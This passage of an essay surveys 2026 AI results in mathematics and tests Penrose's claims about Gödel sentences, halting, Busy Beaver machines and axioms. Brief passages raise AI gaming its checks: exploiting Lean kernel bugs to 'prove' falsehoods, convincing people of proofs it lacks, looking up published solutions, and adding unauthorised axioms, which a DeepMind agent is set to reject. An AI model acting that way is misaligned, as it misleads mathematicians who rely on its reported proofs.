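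Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth force. They used models from several companies, including OpenAI. Terence Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that the pair had made a breakthrough towards the corresponding result for Navier–Stokes but had not quite reached it. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on Navier–Stokes after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem.

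OpenAI acknowledges that it started work on September 1 because of a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and that the rumour turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that the letter criticised AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on mathematical understanding.

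The dispute matters less for the non-computability thesis than for the people involved. At worst, OpenAI's system benefited from drafts that Alpöge and Buckmaster wrote with extensive help from language models, and those drafts did not contain the Navier–Stokes proof. The hardest human contribution to discount is the cascade strategy, which was already public. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own.

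### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In a 3-SAT problem, the task is to find out whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets every condition on a list. Each condition offers three options, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables there are 2^n possible assignments, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Cleverer methods need far fewer steps than trying them all, but the number still grows exponentially in the worst case.

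In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Computer scientists used it to argue that many other problems are hard too. A single algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps would refute it. This bound means that for every constant c > 1, the number of steps is below c^n once n is large enough.

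On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released such an algorithm, with a proof that it works. Anthropic's also counts the assignments that meet the conditions. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. "No human input" describes the search for the algorithm. People had chosen the problem, and *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) lists 92 references to earlier work.

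Machines also did most of the writing and checking. The preprint server that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it as mainly AI-generated text and says people understand "some parts" of it. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that AI models wrote the Lean proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it. Three academics whom OpenAI recruited, without pay or confidentiality agreements, organised a human review of its proof. Voss's *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi are among those examining it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

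Neither algorithm will solve a practical problem faster. Anthropic's is faster than trying every assignment only when there are more than 10^10000 variables. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's tries every assignment unless the number of variables or conditions is at least 2^131071, a number with more than 39,000 digits. This makes little difference to their value as evidence of machine ability, because the hypothesis was a mathematical claim about how running time grows. The models had to find an algorithm that contradicts it and prove that the algorithm works at sizes nobody could test.

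### The Riemann hypothesis

All the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis in its original form says that these zeros all lie on the critical line, where the real part is exactly 1/2. For more than a century, mathematicians could not rule out zeros arbitrarily close to the edges of the strip.

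By October 2026, an OpenAI system had proved that every zero lies within 3/8 of the critical line, so its real part is between 1/8 and 7/8. This limits the error in Gauss's estimate of the number of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8), compared with roughly √x if the full Riemann hypothesis holds. For x = 10^100, there are about 4 × 10^97 primes, x^(7/8) is about 3 × 10^87, and √x is 10^50. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the weaker result already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

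Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on November 20. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his note, which describes how he and Claude divided the work. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers and a version of the Riemann hypothesis had already been proved. Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a function that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution. For example, (x − 1)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 1. A polynomial's degree limits its number of zeros, counted with multiplicity, so a higher multiplicity at each solution means there can be fewer solutions.

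Multiplicity is easy to define for polynomials because they can be differentiated, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge combined two ideas that worked in a simplified "toy" setting and found the corresponding situation for the real problem. This led the pair to consider a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift imitating some multiplicity. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts for a sum of length X. Alpöge says this detail would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that there were dozens of comparable moments. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

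On this account, a person chose the direction and the machine invented much of what was needed to follow it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also judged that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seemed to need the expertise of the person guiding the AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore weaker evidence than the unit distance result that machines can work alone, but much better evidence that they can contribute to very difficult mathematics. Another company's AI may also have helped, since Alpöge's timeline of the work, which covers less than six weeks, begins on October 6 with an OpenAI announcement about a "Stepanov determinant".

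Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more than people have ever written in that language. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof after independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. A 76,000-line version appeared on November 25, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

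Experts could not follow the outline in Alpöge's note, and one told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had been writing his own proof for months. His draft is more than 900 pages, and he says it is far from ready.

### Who should get the credit?

AI companies credit authorship differently. OpenAI lists only itself as the author of its recent mathematical results, Anthropic lists Claude, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026, which says that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not automated systems. David Holmes, who helped write it, points out that an "author" has traditionally had several roles, including having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for errors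 and answering questions. An AI system can have the idea and write the text but cannot take responsibility.

The thesis depends on who had the ideas. Gowers noted that the unit distance proof "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but did not think any human should get credit for the solution. Mathematicians also rely on their predecessors' theorems, and nobody concludes from this that they have no insight of their own. A defender of the practical reading can more reasonably point to choices that people made during the work on a solution, such as Alpöge's choice of setting or OpenAI's decision to share findings between groups of agents. Nobody intervened in this way on the unit distance problem or, by Anthropic's account, in the search for its 3-SAT algorithm.

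### The wider record

The four results are part of a much longer list. A few days after the unit distance announcement, Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaProof Nexus had settled nine more Erdős problems, with complete proofs in Lean. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) adds that many of them were in additive combinatorics, which studies sums of sets of numbers. In the same month, Sawin and others refuted a conjecture by Erdős and Endre Szemerédi about sums and products of real numbers. People did almost all of that work, but the AI's unit distance construction had directly inspired them.

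OpenAI published ten results on August 1 and 706 on October 6, a release that mathematicians now call "The Drop". On November 24 it released solutions to two more problems. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimisation. Both concern linear programming, which means maximising a quantity such as profit under constraints such as limited labour and materials. The possible solutions form a polyhedron, usually in many dimensions, and if a best solution exists, there is generally one at a corner.

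The first result is a "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programming, an efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The second disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges connects any two corners, where "short" means that the path's length is at most a fixed power of the size of the problem. So no method that only walks along the edges can be fast in every case, and the new algorithm must work another way.

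*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved within six months during the wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Mentions are an imperfect measure of importance, because a conjecture that other papers assume will score highly even if few people are trying to prove it. But the ranking gives a better idea of how much of mathematics AI has affected than a list of successes does, because it includes unsolved problems and does not depend on which successes companies choose to announce.

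The same analysis tested Gowers's suspicion that AI is especially suited to finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The Riemann hypothesis does not fit the suspicion, because its proof has to cover infinitely many zeros, and finding a single example could not have established it.

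### Failures and neglected problems

Companies announce the problems their models solve and say much less about the ones they don't. Aaronson notes that OpenAI's model failed on hundreds of problems that received less attention than the unit distance conjecture. Wood warns that the result doesn't reflect all the times an AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof, and she thinks it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

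OpenAI disclosed more than usual about failures in its account of its Navier–Stokes effort. The company started with all six open Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and solved one. Its agents produced about 300 billion tokens, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes, so more than half of the output concerned other problems. Staff moved agents off those problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so the failures do not show that the system could not have solved them. The effort cost far more than the $300 per problem that Adamczewski and Bloom allowed in their test.

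A low success rate would matter to someone deciding whether to rely on these systems, but it does much less to support the practical reading. Mathematicians also fail at most of the famous problems they attempt, and nobody infers that their successes involved no insight.

A better objection is that many problems may have stayed open only because nobody with the right knowledge had tried them in the right way. As Daniel Litt observes in the companion paper, AI systems can work through entire lists of problems, while human mathematicians choose a few and study them deeply. Such neglect explains much of the unit distance result, because most people had been trying to prove the conjecture and few geometers know the relevant number theory. It cannot explain the Riemann hypothesis, which number theorists had tried to prove in every way they could think of since 1859.

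### What a Lean certificate guarantees

Once Lean has accepted a proof, nobody has to read the steps, which is why mathematicians could accept 17 million lines within a day.

As with AlphaProof's translated olympiad problems, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. If someone defines "smooth" incorrectly in Lean, a valid proof about "smooth" flows may be irrelevant to the Navier–Stokes problem. Checking a statement and its definitions takes far less work than checking the proof, but it requires expertise. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that the Lean version proves a weaker bound than the paper announces. That bound is still subexponential, so it refutes the hypothesis.

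A certificate also does not show that an accompanying paper is correct, because the paper can explain the argument badly or contain an error that the Lean proof avoids. Anthropic says that AI models, "not a mechanical check", compared its 3-SAT paper with the Lean proof, so a reader who relies on the paper depends partly on those models' judgement.

The checker could also be wrong. Aaronson points out that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed people to prove that 0 = 1, and that an AI that tried hard enough could almost certainly exploit such bugs to "prove" something false. Running a proof through several independently written checkers reduces this risk, because the same false step would have to get past all of them. When he wrote in November, several AI results had needed retraction, but none of them had Lean certificates.

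## Can machines do the specific things the arguments single out?

The abilities Penrose named include seeing that a Gödel sentence is true, seeing that a program never halts, and knowing when to accept a stronger axiom. A machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not directly test these, but researchers have tested machines on most of them, often for reasons unrelated to Penrose.

### Gödel sentences

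Computers have been able to check proofs of Gödel's incompleteness theorems for decades, although people wrote the proofs. Natarajan Shankar checked the first theorem with the Boyer–Moore theorem prover in 1986, and Russell O'Connor did so again in 2003 with Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. In 2013 Lawrence Paulson checked both theorems in another proof assistant, Isabelle, apparently the first time the second had been checked by computer. Paulson's version concerns a theory of finite sets about as strong as Peano arithmetic. It shows that if the theory is consistent, the theory can neither prove nor refute its Gödel sentence, and the sentence is true. Isabelle's logic is strong enough to prove the theory consistent, so it can also prove the result without assuming consistency.

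Two projects tried to make a program find Gödel's argument. Kurt Ammon reported in *An Automatic Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (1993) that a program called SHUNYATA had discovered a proof. Critics objected that Ammon's setup of the problem had already supplied most of it. Wilfried Sieg and Clinton Field were more explicit about what they supplied in *Automated Search for Gödel's Proofs* (2005). They gave their program the diagonal lemma, which lets you construct a sentence that refers to itself, along with the basic facts about how a system can represent its own proofs. The program then found proofs of both incompleteness theorems, but it didn't have to invent the diagonal lemma, which is the clever part of Gödel's argument.

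Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of whether current language models can construct and justify a Gödel sentence. A simple test would show little, because the argument is in many textbooks and a model could repeat it. A better test would use a system whose consistency textbooks don't already cover.

Something close to this happened in November 2026 with New Foundations, a set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. For most of a century, nobody knew whether it was consistent. According to a wiki entry that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, a Busy Beaver researcher used GPT-6 Astra on November 16 to find a 192-state Turing machine that halts if and only if New Foundations is inconsistent. The claim that this machine never halts is therefore equivalent to the claim that New Foundations is consistent, and Feferman points out that a system's consistency statement is equivalent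 to its Gödel sentence.

GPT-6 Astra also helped to justify the statement. It found an argument that New Foundations is consistent if a better-understood variant is, and Claude Fable 5.2 formalized the argument in Lean. The variant allows objects that have no members but differ from the empty set. Randall Holmes had already proved New Foundations consistent, and Sky Wilshaw had completed a Lean version in 2024, but the new argument is different and establishes a new link between the two theories. Logicians ordinarily come to trust a system by reducing its consistency to that of another, as this argument does.

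Writing down a consistency statement is mechanical, but writing a short one takes skill. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built a machine with 7,910 states whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TYBR*, by 2025 people had reduced this to 432 states for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. In September 2026 a Twitter user working with GPT-6 Astra announced machines for ZFC with 387, then 314, then 256 states within nine days.

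People are not known to have a better way of judging whether a system is consistent. Quine published a second system in 1940, and J. Barkley Rosser derived a contradiction from it two years later. In a comment on the blog post *Incompleteness ex machina* (Aaronson, 2018), Aaronson argues that neither people nor machines can be completely sure a formal system is consistent when nobody has proved it.

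### Programs that never halt

The Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is a good test of the ability to see that programs never halt. It concerns all the Turing machines that have n states, use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start on a tape full of zeros. Some of these machines halt and others run forever. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

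If you knew BB(n), you could settle the halting problem for every n-state machine by running it for BB(n) + 1 steps. If it was still going, it would never halt. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n. Finding a particular value means proving that every machine that runs longer than the longest known halting run never halts.

The first values are small, with BB(2) = 6, BB(3) = 21 and BB(4) = 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but it was not until 2024 that an online collaboration called bbchallenge finished the proof that no five-state machine halts after more steps, and checked it in Coq. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes how the proof decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts.

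Most of these decisions came from "deciders", programs that recognise one kind of endless behaviour. The loop detector in Penrose's halting argument is a simple example. Each decider is a sound algorithm, so each misses some machines, and the collaborators kept inventing new ones. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. This is fairly close to Penrose's picture of mathematicians stepping outside one method after another. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) say in *At the Limits of Computability* that the community did this work without any artificial intelligence.

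AI systems have since repeated some of this work. In February 2026 Tristan Stérin, who founded bbchallenge, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a formal proof of the four-state value. He reports in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, 2026) that he had to restrict the model's tools to keep it from looking up the published solution. In July Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the five-state proof into Lean, except for the proofs for two especially difficult machines. The last of these proofs was in Lean by July 25, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter *TMBR* (2026).

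They have also settled cases that people had not. The "beeping" Busy Beaver problem asks how long a machine can run before it uses one of its states for the last time, even if it then runs forever in the others. It is harder in general than the original problem, because it would remain uncomputable even with an oracle that answered every halting question. On August 2, a contributor called carrino used Claude to resolve the last 290 unsolved four-state machines. According to the August issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), this proved that the answer for four states is 32,779,478.

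A more telling example comes from Fractran, a programming language in which each program is a list of fractions. The computer repeatedly multiplies a number by the first fraction that gives a whole number, and stops when none does. The program "3/2" turns 8 into 12, 18 and then 27, where it stops. In August a contributor used Claude Opus 4.8 to write two new deciders, which potentially reduced the unsolved programs of size 23 from 21,233 to 694. The contributor and Claude then settled 602 of those individually. Penrose argues that no fixed sound decider can catch every program that runs forever. That does not rule out an algorithm proposing new deciders, as Claude did here, for people or proof assistants to check.

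### Six states and the Antihydra

Nobody knows the value of BB(6). The record-holding machine, which a contributor called mxdys found in June 2025, runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. Its value is the height of a second tower of tens, whose value is the height of a third. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation. So even when a machine does halt, proving it may require a mathematical argument.

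The best-known obstacle is a six-state machine called Antihydra. bbchallenge gives a short program that does the same thing. The program starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. It adds 2 to the counter if the number is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd. Then it increases the number by half of itself, rounding down, and repeats. It halts if the counter ever reaches −1.

The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and after these eight steps the counter is at 10. The program can halt only if more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared. If odd and even numbers appeared as randomly as heads and tails in fair coin flips, the counter would rise by half a point per step on average, and each extra point would cut the chance of ever reaching −1 by more than a third. The bbchallenge paper puts the chance of halting at less than 10^−200,000,000.

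Almost everyone therefore believes that Antihydra runs forever, but nobody can prove it. The numbers in its sequence are not random, and mathematicians have no good way to show that such a sequence behaves as if it were. Antihydra resembles the Collatz problem, in which you repeatedly halve a number if it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. The Collatz conjecture is that you always reach 1. Brubaker reports in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra* that researchers do not expect to find BB(6) any time soon, because they would first have to understand Antihydra.

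There has been much more progress on other six-state machines. At the end of June 2026, 1,094 remained unsolved, counting equivalent machines once. That number fell to 999 by the end of August, 797 by the end of September and, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 608 by October 30. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) calls the growing use of AI solvers a large factor in that month's increase in solved machines. In August, mxdys used a language model to produce proofs for 20 machines, two of which had passed review when that month's issue came out. The model also wrote 32 other proofs in Rocq and helped mxdys find settings that let existing deciders handle ten more machines.

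Dos Santos and colleagues describe a Google DeepMind system that tries to work out what an unsolved machine is doing. It runs the machine for five million steps, looks for repeating patterns on the tape, and prompts Gemini to write a short program that predicts how each pattern changes. Gemini can then test the program on tapes it chooses, because the first five million steps may not include every important case. For Antihydra, a first version of the rules omits the halting condition because the simulation never reaches it. Gemini can find the condition by starting the machine with the counter at zero and an odd number. Gemini then writes a proof in prose, and other agents translate it into Lean.

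The system found and proved exact arithmetic rules for 15 machines that people had already studied and 11 that nobody had analysed. For each of the 11, it turned the question of whether the machine halts into a question about a sequence of numbers, much as people had done for Antihydra. It did not determine whether any of the 11 halts.

In one case, though, a machine proof has settled whether a program halts, a question people had failed to settle. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia presented a 120-state Turing machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the hypothesis in November, so we now know that this machine never halts.

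People proved the value of BB(5) without AI, and AI systems have not found a new value of the standard Busy Beaver function. But people are not known to have an ability here that the systems lack. Both make progress by looking for patterns, inventing methods that cover more cases and checking them, and both are stuck on Antihydra. Aaronson has conjectured that ZF cannot settle the value of BB(20). If he is right, mathematicians will need new axioms to find it, and they will have to choose the right ones.

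### Goodstein's theorem

Penrose's favourite example of going beyond a set of axioms is Goodstein's theorem, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with any exponents also written in base 2. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written in base 3 in the same way, then replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it, and so on.

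Take the sequence that starts at 4, which is 2². Replacing the 2s with 3s and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26, which is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 in base 3. Replacing the 3s with 4s and subtracting 1 gives 41, and the next numbers are 60 and 83. The sequence keeps growing for an extremely long time, but it reaches zero after about 3 × 2^402,653,211 steps, a number with about 121 million digits. Goodstein's theorem says that every such sequence reaches zero, whatever number it starts from.

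The proof replaces the base with ω, the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals extend the whole numbers past infinity, and they have the useful property that no sequence of them can decrease forever. The sequence starting from 4 then becomes

ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, ω²·2 + ω·2, ω²·2 + ω + 5, ...

Changing the base from 3 to 4 does not change the ordinal, because both become ω. Subtracting 1 always makes the ordinal smaller. The ordinals therefore decrease at every step, and since they cannot decrease forever, the sequence must reach zero.

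Peano arithmetic can prove Goodstein's theorem for any particular starting number, since the whole calculation is finite. For any fixed tower of ωs, it can also prove that ordinals below the tower cannot decrease forever. But the full theorem requires this for towers of every height at once, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

Proof assistants can check a proof of the theorem because their axioms are much stronger than Peano arithmetic. Pierre Castéran and Évelyne Contejean included a proof in a Coq library in 2006, along with a calculation of the length of the sequence that starts from 4. As with Paulson's work, people supplied the argument.

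Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI system trained only on Peano arithmetic would think of using ordinals. Comparing it with people would be difficult anyway, because Reuben Goodstein had already learned about ordinals from Georg Cantor's 19th-century theory and didn't have to come up with them from Peano arithmetic alone. ZFC, which easily proves his theorem, was also already in use. A model that has read the same mathematics can use the same idea.

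### How far to extend a system

Proving Goodstein's theorem takes one step beyond Peano arithmetic. Penrose also thinks people can keep taking such steps without end, a process Alan Turing studied in 1939.

Let F₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let F₁ be F₀ with the extra axiom "F₀ is consistent", let F₂ be F₁ with the extra axiom "F₁ is consistent", and so on. A short program can write down these axioms forever. A program can also combine all the systems into one, called F_ω, and add the axiom that F_ω is consistent.

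The difficulty is deciding how far to go. To get past each infinite stage, you need a program that lists the stages before it. The new system deserves trust only if that list is properly ordered, with no stage that depends on itself and no endless backward chain of stages. No algorithm can accept all the programs that produce proper lists without also accepting some that do not.

Turing proved that systems built in this way settle every true never-halts statement, and Feferman notes that they do so at a "surprisingly low level". This sounds like a way around Gödel's theorem, but the proof depends on a trick:

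1. Take any program P that never halts. Make a list that begins F₀, F₁, F₂ and continues in this way for as long as P keeps running.
2. Add an instruction for what to do if P halts. In that case, the next item is a system containing everything on the list, including itself, and the axiom that all of this is consistent.
3. Let L be the combination of everything on the list. If P halted, L would contain the axiom "L is consistent", so by Gödel's second theorem L would be inconsistent.
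4. Now add the axiom "L is consistent" to L. The new system can follow the reasoning in step 3, so it proves that P never halts.

This works for every P that never halts, and it takes only one step beyond the first infinite stage. But if P halts, the list is improper and the new system is worthless, so you have to know that P never halts before you can trust the system's proof of it.

In 1962 Feferman extended Turing's result to all statements of arithmetic by adding a stronger reflection principle, which says roughly that whatever a system proves about each number is true of that number. He agreed with Penrose that no mechanical procedure can carry out the whole process.

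But to carry it out, people would need to recognise proper lists however complicated the lists became, and there is no evidence that anyone can. Set theorists propose stronger and stronger axioms, but they sometimes choose badly. In 1967 William Reinhardt proposed an axiom about an extremely large kind of infinity. Four years later Kenneth Kunen showed that it contradicts the axiom of choice.

When a reader suggested that a computer could add unproved conjectures as axioms, Aaronson replied that no algorithm can choose them infallibly. He thought this mattered little for AI, which would only need to be "as good as humans or better". Nobody seems to have compared how well people and AI systems choose new axioms. One difficulty is that the interesting cases have no established answers to check the choices against.

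### Lean's fixed axioms

Lean is much stronger than Peano arithmetic and somewhat stronger than ZFC. *The Type Theory of Lean*, Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis, shows that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC is consistent together with axioms saying, for every finite number n, that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite number so large that the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. Lean can therefore prove that ZFC is consistent, and so that the Gödel sentence of ZFC is true. It cannot do the same for its own logic unless that logic is inconsistent.

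The machine proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes result and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis all stay within one fixed formal system, and none required a person or a machine to go beyond Lean's axioms.

A defender of Penrose could say that AI systems have therefore never shown the ability he cares about most. This is true of their Lean-checked results, but it is also true of nearly all the theorems people have proved, because ordinary mathematics stays within ZFC. Aaronson noted in 2018 that nobody knew whether any major open problem outside set theory was undecidable in Gödel's sense. Since then we have learned that the Riemann hypothesis is not beyond Lean's axioms.

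AI provers also stay within those axioms for a practical reason. An AI agent can add a new axiom in Lean with one line, just as a person can, but developers forbid this because an agent that could choose its own axioms could "prove" anything by assuming it. In DeepMind's Busy Beaver system, one agent's job is to reject proofs that use unauthorised axioms. A mathematician who submitted a proof of a famous conjecture from a new axiom would face the same objection.

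### Tilings

Deciding whether a set of shapes can cover the plane is equivalent to deciding whether a program never halts, so the tiling examples raise no new question in principle, but they provide another way to compare people and programs.

The simplest version uses Wang tiles, which are squares with coloured edges. You can use any number of copies of each tile, but you can't rotate them, and touching edges must have the same colour. In *An Aperiodic Set of 11 Wang Tiles* (2015), Emmanuel Jeandel and Michael Rao used computers to show that every set of ten or fewer tiles either fails to fill some finite region or can cover the plane in a repeating pattern. Their computer search also found a set of 11 tiles that covers the plane but never in a repeating pattern, though people supplied the main idea for proving this.

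It can be hard to judge by eye whether even a small set of tiles can fill the plane. In August 2026 contributors to the Busy Beaver wiki described a set of nine Wang tiles that can fill a 17 × 17 square but nothing larger. Someone who had filled a 15 × 15 square might reasonably expect to continue forever.

David Smith, a retired print technician who liked playing with shapes, made the most famous recent discovery in this area in 2022. He found a 13-sided tile, called the "hat", that covers the plane only in patterns that never repeat. He and three colleagues proved this in 2023, with some help from a computer. Mathematicians had been looking for such a tile for decades.

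Nobody seems to have tested current AI systems on unfamiliar tiling problems of this kind, so people have the better record of finding remarkable single tiles. Smith's discovery shows that one person recognised one very unusual shape, but nobody has shown that people can judge every set of tiles correctly, which Penrose's argument requires.

### The blocked chess position

In the chess puzzle that the Penrose Institute publicised in 2017, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, while White has only a king and four pawns. A traditional chess program scores a position largely by counting the pieces, so it scores this one as an easy win for Black. But White's pawns block the queen and rooks, and the bishops all move on dark squares, so they can never attack a king on a light one. The game is therefore a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

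Chess players call this a fortress. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (2012), by Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, describes a simple way for a program to detect one. If a player is really winning, the program's score for that player usually rises as it searches further ahead. In a fortress, the score stays about the same because the deeper search finds no progress. A program can therefore detect that something is wrong with its score without picturing the wall as a human does.

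DeepMind tested positions of this kind. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Tom Zahavy, Vivek Veeriah and colleagues trained a team of chess players based on AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. They rewarded the players for playing differently from one another, so that one might find a plan the others overlooked. The team solved twice as many difficult puzzles as AlphaZero alone, and these included Penrose's positions.

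People still judge the 2017 position better than a traditional program does. A reasonably good player can see within a minute that it is a draw, while the program may keep scoring it as a huge advantage for Black even as it makes the right moves for White. But this weakness comes from how such programs score positions, and DeepMind's team overcame it with more varied training on ordinary computers.

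## Can AI systems discover conjectures and concepts as well as prove theorems?

Before anyone can prove a theorem, someone has to think of the statement and define the concepts in it. Now that machines can prove difficult theorems, people often look for human insight at this earlier stage. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes crediting a paper's author only for what standard AI tools could not reproduce, such as choosing the problem, creating concepts or organising a theory. In *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?*, Aschieri distinguishes "analytic" intelligence, which solves problems by modifying known concepts, from "synthetic" intelligence, which creates new ones.

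Some readers of Penrose have made the same move. After an OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture, ejhong's *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"* quoted a chatbot's suggestion that most of mathematics might be computable, apart from a "thin, strange seam" that includes inventing new frameworks. This is only partly a retreat, because Penrose had always thought that consciousness judges which ideas are good. But it makes AI systems' record at posing questions relevant to the practical reading of the thesis.

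### Searching for numerical patterns

Programs have proposed conjectures since the 1970s. One called Graffiti compared the properties of many graphs (networks of points and lines) and suggested general rules, some of which mathematicians went on to study. The Ramanujan Machine, which a team at the Technion in Israel introduced in 2019, looks for formulas for constants such as e and π. One of its discoveries is

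e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − ...))).

Stopping at 4 − 1/5 gives 3.8. Adding one more level gives 3.7857, and the next two give 3.7845 and 3.78443. The exact value is about 3.78442.

Raayoni, Gottlieb and colleagues (2019), in *The Ramanujan Machine*, describe how the program finds such formulas:

1. It calculates a huge number of these nested fractions to about ten digits and stores the values in a table.
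2. It calculates many simple expressions containing the constant, such as e/(e − 2), and looks up each value in the table.
3. It recalculates any matches to more digits and discards those that no longer agree.

With a million fractions and a million expressions, the table lets the program make two million calculations instead of comparing a trillion pairs.

The team checked its conjectures to as many as 2,000 digits, which makes coincidence very unlikely but does not prove them. The formula above was easy to prove, and other mathematicians soon proved many more, though some were still open when the team revised its paper in 2020.

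Srinivasa Ramanujan, after whom the program is named, wrote down dozens of such formulas and considered them revelations from a goddess. A fairly simple search can find similar ones without explaining why they hold. However, people chose the constants and the type of fraction, and the program could not distinguish important formulas from unimportant ones.

### Learning which quantities are related

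A second approach uses a neural network to help mathematicians decide where to look. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues applied it to knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by its invariants, quantities that stay the same however you bend or stretch it. Some invariants come from algebra, such as a whole number called the signature, and others come from the geometry of the space around the knot, such as that space's volume. The team suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds.

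The researchers trained a network to predict the signature of a knot from its geometric invariants, using 2.7 million examples. It did much better than chance, so the signature and the invariants were connected. The researchers then measured how much the prediction changed when they slightly changed each input. Three inputs affected it most, and a second network that used only those three was almost as accurate.

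Mathematicians combined the three into a new quantity, the "natural slope", and noticed that it was roughly twice the signature. They conjectured that the difference between the slope and twice the signature is always less than c₁ × volume + c₂, for some constants c₁ and c₂. Several large datasets supported this, but the mathematicians then constructed knots that violate it. They eventually proved that the difference is at most

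c × volume / r³,

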